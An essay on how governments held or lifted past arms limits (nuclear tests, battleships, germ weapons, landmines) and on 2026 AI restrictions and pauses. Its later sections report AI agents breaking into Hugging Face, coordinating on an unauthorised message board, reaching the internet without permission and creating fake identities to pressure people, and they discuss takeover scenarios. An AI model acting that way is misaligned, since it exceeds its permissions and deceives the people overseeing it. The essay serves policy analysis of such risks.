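Governments have limited weapons before, even when a rival was, or might have been, continuing its own programs. The cases below cover nuclear tests, battleships, biological weapons, bombers on airborne alert and landmines. None involved a weapon trying to seize control, so they are only an analogy. They still show how long officials held back, what they could see of the rival's activity, and what finally changed their minds.

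### Nuclear testing

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. According to the United Nations, fallout accidentally contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died, and Burr and Montford write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that radiation certainly played a part.

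The United States kept testing for another four years and eight months after the accident. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, played down the fallout. He and senior Pentagon officials argued that the country needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower wanted to stop but was reluctant to overrule them. He worried about his country's reputation and told his advisers in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

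The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing first, announcing a unilateral halt at the end of March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed by late September. This halt of about six months is the closest case in the nuclear record to a superpower stopping alone while its rival continued. Moscow probably stopped partly for propaganda, so the episode may be a poor guide to what a government that stops out of fear would do.

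In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to police a test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations would begin, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States stopped on that date, but Soviet tests went on into November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped as well, so its open breach in the first week did not end the limit.

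The negotiators failed to agree on a treaty. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced in December that the moratorium would expire at the end of the month and that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. Neither superpower tested for another 20 months, although no agreement stopped them. Burr and Montford describe constant pressure from the Pentagon to resume. Critics worked out elaborate ways the Soviet Union might cheat, and new data wrongly suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought.

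Khrushchev's generals were pressing him too, and he gave way first. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, ending a moratorium that had lasted 34 months. Four days later, Kennedy ordered the United States to resume underground tests (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*), and the first took place on 15 September.

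The United States could respond this quickly only with underground tests. Its atmospheric tests did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. In a televised address, which the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months and then carried out more than 40 tests in two months. American officials had missed the preparations, although anyone could detect the explosions themselves.

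Kennedy also explained why the United States would not stop nuclear testing again and stand ready to restart. He said top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not "be kept fully alert on a stand-by basis". A government that halted AI research and planned to restart on news of a foreign breakthrough would have the same problem.

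The breach did the United States only limited harm, because it had a margin of safety. The day before the Soviet tests began, the White House (1961) called American weapons "wholly adequate". Kennedy later judged that the tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but that another series might if the West made no further progress.

Both governments still wanted some kind of ban. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) ruled out another indefinite moratorium, so a ban would need a treaty, and a treaty covering underground tests would need inspections. American officials wanted eight to ten inspections a year and might have settled for five, while the Soviet Union would allow two or three at most. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe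 this problem, in which the openness needed to prove compliance is itself dangerous.

The treaty of 5 August 1963 avoided the problem of verification by leaving out underground tests and banning only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. Neither superpower has broken that ban in more than 63 years, but it hardly slowed weapons development. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 683 of America's 1,030 tests after 1963. The treaty removed the fallout that had frightened the public and let military testing continue underground. A government could similarly ban the public release of AI models for decades while its defence ministry kept training larger ones.

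Underground tests stopped much later. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in September 1992. This second moratorium has lasted 34 years, although a 1996 treaty banning all tests has never come into force. The United States benefits from the moratorium because it has carried out 1,030 tests to China's 45 and can maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

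Rivals still suspect one another. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found it unclear whether he meant explosions. Russia regards the order as a threat to the moratorium and says it will respond if the United States tests (Zakharova, 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*). American officials allege that China is testing secretly in a way that muffles the blast. The United States set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*), which shows that a leading state that benefits from a limit can respond to suspicion by improving detection.

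### Battleships between the wars

Cost and rivalry led to the naval treaties, not an accident. The treaty signed in Washington on 6 February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that accepting less would still reduce the American threat, because the United States would have to shrink its own fleet.

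The treaty bound all the main rivals but provided for no inspectors. Navies could count one another's battleships because these took years to build in large shipyards, but a ship's exact size was easier to hide. Competition also moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Another agreement limited them in 1930.

Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934. Its ambassador, Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios and did not intend to enlarge its navy aggressively. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), expressed regret in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. Because the treaty required two years' notice, its limits ran until the end of 1936, almost 15 years after the signing.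 Two years gave the other navies enough time to plan new ships, and is far longer than the American lead in AI.

The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement in London on 25 March 1936 without Japan. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* capped battleships at 35,000 tons and required each party to describe a planned ship to the others at least four months before starting to build it. But the limit on guns would rise from 14 to 16 inches if Japan or Italy refused to accept it by April 1937. An "escalator clause" also let a party exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built, bought or authorised a larger ship. The party first had to explain its plans, consult the others and wait three months.

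The United States invoked this clause without proof. Japan refused in February 1938 to disclose its building plans. On 8 March, Hull conceded that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but argued that the refusal itself affected American security (*The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). Press Association's *Naval Force* reported the formal American notice on 1 April. On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British parliament. Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being. The 35,000-ton cap had lasted 27 months since the London treaty was signed.

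Hull's suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. Yet in April 1938, Press Association's *Navy Strength* reported that Japanese naval circles were saying American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships. Someone who could not see into the shipyard could not have told which side was reacting to the other. A government that had halted its AI development would be in Hull's position if its rival refused to answer questions, and a training run is easier to hide than a battleship.

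### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet behaviour. An accident played a small part in his decision. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the outcry brought scrutiny of both chemical and biological weapons.

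The low military value of germ weapons mattered more, as Jonathan Tucker explains in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a history of the decision. They acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the side that used them. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. As the leading nuclear power, the United States therefore stood to gain from discouraging all work on germ weapons.

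An international convention banning biological weapons opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, with no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the facility and said so in 1980, but it had no account from inside the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

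Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped their own programme. A state with its own secret AI programme might find a rival's halt just as hard to believe.

The United States did not return to these weapons, because Soviet cheating had not made them more useful to it. It still had its nuclear deterrent, and it could work on vaccines and detectors, which the convention allows. The boundary between defence and offence was less clear in practice. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed secret American projects that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive. An exemption for defensive AI research would lead to the same argument, but unlike the germ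 research, the exempt work might have great military value.

### Bombers on airborne alert

In the 1960s, the United States kept B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not catch all its bombers on the ground. In January 1966, one of the B-52s collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain, and two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to end the flights, but the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted. The two sides compromised on about four bombers a day.

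On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland with four bombs on board. The Air Force took nuclear weapons off the routine flights almost immediately. It could do so without any Soviet concession because it had about 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and the Navy had 41 missile submarines. Bombers also stayed ready on the ground until the nuclear initiatives of 1991. Most of these substitutes already existed when the Palomares accident led to cuts in the flights, but the military fought to keep some armed flights and gave them up only after the Thule crash.

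The flights resumed at least once. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) describes how Nixon secretly sent nuclear-armed B-52s back into the air for a few days in October 1969, 21 months after Thule. He wanted the Soviet Union to fear that he might escalate the war in Vietnam. The bombers, bombs and crews were still available, so resuming the flights took only an order, as would restarting an AI model kept in locked storage.

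### Landmines on Russia's borders

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Campaigners won it by drawing attention to the civilians whom mines kill and maim long after wars end. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland all joined even though Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, never did, and the treaty's terms took effect for them between 2003 and 2013. This was unilateral restraint towards the rival that mattered most to them.

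Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and laid mines there on a vast scale. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal, citing the greater military threat. Finland announced on 1 April that it also planned to withdraw. After the required six months' notice, the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

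The five states, all neighbours of Russia, had kept the mine ban for between 153 and 266 months. They left because they had come to think that they might soon have to slow an invading army, and mines are a cheap way to do that. Verification was not the issue, since everybody already knew that Russia had mines, and Russia had broken no promise about them. The joint announcement came 37 months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Norway, which also belongs to NATO and borders Russia, stayed in the convention, so the threat did not make leaving the only option.

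### The cases side by side

Several cases involved more than one limit, and the table lists those separately. Durations for limits still in place run to December 2026.

| Limit | Did an accident prompt it? | Was the rival bound? | What could outsiders check? | What ended or preserved it? | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1958** | Partly, through alarm about fallout | No | Most tests | The Soviet Union resumed while the West was still testing | About 6 |
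| **Test moratorium, 1958–61** | Partly, through alarm about fallout | By parallel pledges only | Most tests, but not preparations | Secret Soviet preparation, then open resumption | 34 |
| **Ban on tests above ground, 1963** | Partly, through alarm about fallout | Yes | Nearly everything banned | Tests continued underground | 760 so far |
| **Battleship ratios, 1922–36** | No | Yes | Number of ships, but not exact size | Japan rejected its lower share | 179 |
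| **35,000-ton cap in the London treaty, 1936–38** | No | No; Japan stayed out | Little in Japan | Japanese secrecy led the parties to raise the cap | 27 |
| **American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969** | Slightly | Not at first; later by a convention it broke | Almost nothing | Low military value and nuclear deterrence | 684 so far |
| **End of routine airborne nuclear alert, 1968** | Yes | No | Not relevant | Missiles and submarines did the job | 706 so far, with a brief lapse in 1969 |
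| **Landmine ban in five states bordering Russia** | No | No | Russia's mines were no secret | Fear of invasion | 153 to 266 |

### Why some limits held

Military value explains most of this pattern. American officials thought they lost little by giving up germ weapons or airborne alert. Japan wanted more battleships, and Russia's neighbours wanted mines, because they thought they might need them in a war. The rival's conduct explains much less. The United States did not resume its germ weapons programme even though the Soviet Union massively violated the biological weapons convention. Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty though Russia had not violated it.

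A weapon's value depends partly on what else can do the same job. Missiles replaced bombers kept in the air, underground nuclear tests replaced atmospheric ones, and simulations later replaced much of the underground testing. Each substitute was already working, or nearly so, when the limit began. A government that banned frontier AI could fall back on older models, but these would have to compete with a rival's models that improved every few months, whereas a missile that could replace a bomber in 1968 could still do so in 1970.

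Timely detection mattered most when the capability was valuable. The United States had no proof of Soviet germ weapons for more than a decade and kept its own limit throughout. Japan's refusal to answer questions was enough to break a limit on battleships. Even prompt detection did not save the test moratorium, because each side saw only the other's finished test and not the months of preparation before it. Gan's response window would have to start when a rival's preparations become visible, which for AI might mean when new chips appear or researchers go missing.

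Limits on valuable weapons also lasted longer when they bound both sides more formally. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests alone for six months, both superpowers stopped them under parallel pledges for 34 months, and the Washington Naval Treaty lasted 179 months. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the theory that states hold back more easily when their rivals have accepted the same limit.

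By these standards, frontier AI looks more like battleships or nuclear tests than like germ weapons. It has obvious military uses, its substitutes would soon be outdated, and outsiders cannot easily see what a rival is doing. But a government that believed it could not control the system would see it much as Nixon's advisers saw germ weapons, as liable to harm the side that used it. How long the limit lasted would depend on how long officials believed this.

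### Where the comparison is weak

Historians remember these arms limits because something dramatic happened to them, and pay less attention to uneventful ones. How long the limits lasted also doesn't give a failure rate, because several are still in force and nobody knows when they will end.

Hindsight also affects how we judge a weapon's value. Biological weapons look useless partly because the United States gave them up. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on them, so its leaders evidently thought they were useful. Two rivals might disagree as sharply about the value of a dangerous AI system.

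Unlike nuclear testing, AI is also a general technology with a commercial market. More than a billion people use it, and businesses depend on it. A ban on training would leave existing products running, but companies would lose the sales they expected from better ones. Investors and employers, as well as generals, would therefore push to lift an AI limit, and the pressure would probably be greater than in the arms cases.

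AI also develops faster than battleships did. Navies needed years to build one, so a state that discovered cheating usually had time to respond. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he calls the analogy imperfect. He uses the history of the Cold War to argue for AI arms control. But if his comparison is right, the test moratorium comes from the wrong period, because by 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and neither could gain a decisive lead from a few months of testing. During its monopoly, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but kept making bombs while it negotiated. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

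Fallout and bomber crashes harmed bystanders, whereas a failed AI takeover would threaten the officials who decide whether to keep the limit, which is one reason to expect more restraint. None of the five cases can show how long officials' fear of such a threat would last.

### Technologies that states left alone

Two researchers have tried to correct for the attention given to famous arms races. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because technologies that nobody built leave little trace. His examples include states that explored nuclear weapons and then decided against them. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), listing technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their likely value, such as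 nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification of people and some kinds of medical research.

Grace gives the example of human genetic modification, which hardly any countries have pursued even though it might give them a competitive advantage. They held back without negotiating a treaty to stop one another. This counts against the idea that a state will build anything that might put it ahead. She also gives the example of vaccines for strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, which shows that a limit can last for decades despite serious drawbacks.

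Few of these examples involve a rival that was visibly racing ahead for military advantage. The benefits of modifying people would take decades to appear, and a delayed vaccine does not leave a country open to attack. Grace concedes that states may have held back from some weapons because they were not very useful.

The nuclear examples come closer, but many of those states had protection or were under pressure. Sweden gave up its bomb project in the 1960s while expecting that NATO would probably help it in a war with the Soviet Union. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which they depended on for defence. The leading AI state would have no stronger ally to protect it or hold it back. The lists that Maas and Grace compiled are good evidence that states can decline to start on a useful technology, but much weaker evidence that a leading power will stay away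 from one it has already built and seen work.

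## How AI limits were lifted or avoided in 2026

In 2026 the American government restricted two frontier models that people were already using, and OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training for safety reasons. Although no AI system involved tried to gain lasting control over anyone, these cases are the closest real evidence on two premises of the argument: that fear of a rival comes to outweigh fear of AI, and that governments can lift limits quickly.

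### Routes to reopening

A government can usually get a restricted capability back without repealing the limit. It has at least five routes, and some are much easier to see from outside than others:

| Route | How it works | Example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Built-in exemption** | The limit never covered security work | Military systems under the European Union's AI Act | The exemption, but not the work done under it |
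| **Waiver** | An official lets named users or projects through | The partial return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Usually that a waiver exists, but not always who has one |
| **Redefined threshold** | The limit stays, but at a higher level | The rise in the battleship cap from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in 1938 | The new level, if the government publishes it |
| **Classified work** | Restricted work continues or restarts in secret | The Soviet germ weapons programme | Very little |
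| **Non-renewal** | The limit reaches its end date and lapses | The battleship ratios that ended in 1936 | Everything |

The American pause on gain-of-function research had an exemption from the start. Scientists doing this research alter microbes in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural strains are dangerous. In 2014, staff at American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room, though nobody fell ill. On 17 October that year, the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but the head of a funding agency could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security.

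The pause at first covered 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, exempted 10 of them while it was still in force. The agency lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, and the government began reviewing risky projects one at a time instead. Rivalry played little part in the exemptions. Supporters mostly argued that the projects would help with vaccines and treatments, and hardly anyone warned that a foreign laboratory would do the work first.

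The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, exempts security work much more broadly. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. If somebody later uses such a system for civilian work, the Act applies to it. The European Union usually justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

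If the state in the hypothetical case copied this approach, its ban would bind companies but exempt the defence ministry from the first day. The ministry would not need a frightening report about a rival to resume work, and there would be no specific date on which the government gave way.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws.

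Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use its models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rivalry was therefore a stated reason for the limit, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. But this fits the order's narrow purpose, which was to keep a capability away from America's rivals. The order did not stop Anthropic from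 training more capable models.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It later found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, so the order could not have denied China that ability. The government's broader worry was more reasonable, because Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

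The order's legal basis was new and weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

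Pressure to lift the order grew within days. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the government to withdraw it. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide to restore access. They also wanted policy to preserve American leadership in AI.

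The first waiver came on 26 June, two weeks after the order. It let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and Anthropic said these organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure. The version with fewer safeguards came back before the safer one because it was more useful to defenders. Lutnick kept the power to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

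Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said he based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about misuse, and computing power for research.

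The episode lasted 18 days, too short a time for any rival to have made much progress, so fear of being overtaken is a poor explanation for its end. A better explanation is that Anthropic offered a remedy for the specific problem while defenders, customers and members of Congress were pressing for access. The episode gives much stronger support to the premise that governments can lift limits quickly. One cabinet member imposed the order by letter, made an exception in a second letter, and then removed the order without a vote in Congress.

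### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military had been fighting a different set of limits since the start of the year. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the models for "any lawful use" and would contract only with companies that accepted this, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*.

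After months of negotiation failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label that the company said the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It also said that, as far as it knew, the two restrictions had not affected a single government mission.

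Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's response, which was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

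Although a company had set these limits and no law required them, the dispute gives some idea of how a defence ministry might react to a national ban. The Pentagon objected to restrictions that had apparently not hindered it so far, because it did not want anyone else deciding what it could do in future. A ministry with that attitude would probably ask for an exemption as soon as the government drafted a ban, well before a rival caught up.

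It is less clear how much the Pentagon valued the technology itself. It gave up one of the best models available rather than accept two restrictions on it, and could do so because other companies were willing to supply theirs. After a national ban, there would be no other domestic supplier, so the military would have to make its case to the government.

### What the AI agents did

The most serious incident of the year was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Early accounts blamed one or two agents, but investigators at METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, found that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

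OpenAI has acknowledged that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using such a board and reaching the internet without permission. The company did not understand what this meant for its ability to contain its agents. In July it continued the cybersecurity tests after dealing with an outage the agents had caused. Staff might miss a longer attempt to seize control in much the same way if they treated each early sign as a technical fault.

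Other companies then found incidents of their own. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation. A model in development at Meta hacked an outside system during a test. Britain's AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls*, 2026).

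The use of false identities came closest of these incidents to a takeover attempt, because the model was trying to manipulate the people in its way. But getting malicious code into one project is still far from lasting control. No system in these incidents tried to permanently prevent its makers from switching it off.

### How soon the companies restarted training

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the break-in, including part of the training for Astra, an unreleased model. It was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its safety policy required it to pause development at that level until it had worked out further protections.

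OpenAI resumed smaller training runs under stricter controls and held back some larger ones for longer. Its *Path to Astra* records that it restarted one large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It had resumed by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

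These pauses are some evidence that a written rule can make a company stop even when stopping is expensive. They also show how such a rule can limit the length of a pause. OpenAI's policy required it to put better protections in place, which engineers could do in weeks. A policy that required proof that the next model would not try to escape might have paused the training runs for much longer.

Kennedy thought that large laboratories could not stay ready to resume nuclear testing at short notice. OpenAI's experience does not contradict him, because a few weeks is too short for researchers to lose interest or find other work. A year-long ban would properly test his view.

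Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause in August, saying its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had slowed some work, and the leading developers had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, but neither company was stopping.

### From a call to slow down to a voluntary accord

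In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower AI progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had shown how badly a large group of AI systems could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

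Some lawmakers were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but President Trump resisted new safety rules and wanted AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report the results to an independent committee of its board.

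The accord creates no legal duties, although the signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that his adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

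The accord could still help to catch a takeover attempt, especially if the outside auditors have real access. But it contains no cap on training and no requirement to stop after an incident, so the American government had no limit to lift after the summer's break-ins.

Amodei went further in November, when Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but continued smaller-scale research.

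Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This may be partly because research continues during the delay, at Anthropic and at its competitors. A government that copied the measure would slow its country's progress by far less than six weeks, unless it also restricted research and applied the rule to every company.

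### How much rivalry explains

The restraints that ended in 2026 were too brief to give a rival much chance of catching up. The American lead over China is roughly six months, but the June order lasted 18 days, and OpenAI restarted some of its training after two weeks. These restraints did not end because China was found to have caught up.

Rivalry had more influence on which limits people were willing to consider. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. If he means this, a frightening enough incident would outweigh the rivalry for him, though the company has never had to keep the promise.

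Commercial competition explains the companies' quick restarts better than rivalry with China does. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and investors, and every week that one of them goes without training gives the other an advantage. In September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently thought that a public listing could make those decisions harder.

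A national ban would remove part of this pressure, because a company would lose less to domestic competitors that also had to stop. But it would also give all the companies the same reason to lobby for repeal, and they could cite competition with China even if their main concern were lost sales.

Rivalry partly explains President Trump's refusal to impose limits, since he treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. But he also prefers self-regulation and sees AI as a source of national prosperity. An administration with those views might well have rejected strict rules even if China had no advanced AI.

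Finally, many people doubted that the danger was serious. Anthropic argued in June that the flaws in the Amazon report were minor and that other models could find them. Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face break-in was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. People who see little danger in AI can oppose a limit even if they do not fear China.

If China had publicly stopped developing AI at the start of 2026, Lutnick would have lost much of his stated reason for the June order, though Russia would have remained. OpenAI would probably have restarted its training just as quickly, because Anthropic and Google would still have been competing with it. The White House might have faced more pressure to impose limits, because opponents of limits could no longer have said that China would race ahead. The events of 2026 therefore give only weak support to the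 premise that fear of a rival eventually overcomes fear of AI. Fear of AI was never strong enough in Washington to produce a limit on development.

### Would a takeover attempt bring a different response?

The case for expecting another weak response is that governments had several warnings in 2026 and became used to them. By the end of September, three of the accord's signatories had reported models that went beyond their test environments. Each company could describe its own case as a testing failure that it was fixing. If a takeover attempt followed many such reports, officials might at first see it as another incident of the same kind, particularly if the company had already regained control.

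Even so, a real takeover attempt would more likely bring a much stronger response. The government took only three days to restrict Fable and Mythos over a reported bypass that had not led to any known attack. It may have been more willing to act because it was already fighting the company, but it accepted the loss of a product that very many people used. In 2014, a few laboratory accidents that made nobody ill contributed to a pause of more than three years in a field of research. That field was much smaller than AI and had far less commercial value, but its accidents involved no attempt to take control.

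A takeover attempt would also be harder to excuse than the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents in that break-in were only trying to do well on a test. Officials would know that a later, more capable AI might succeed and take away their own power.

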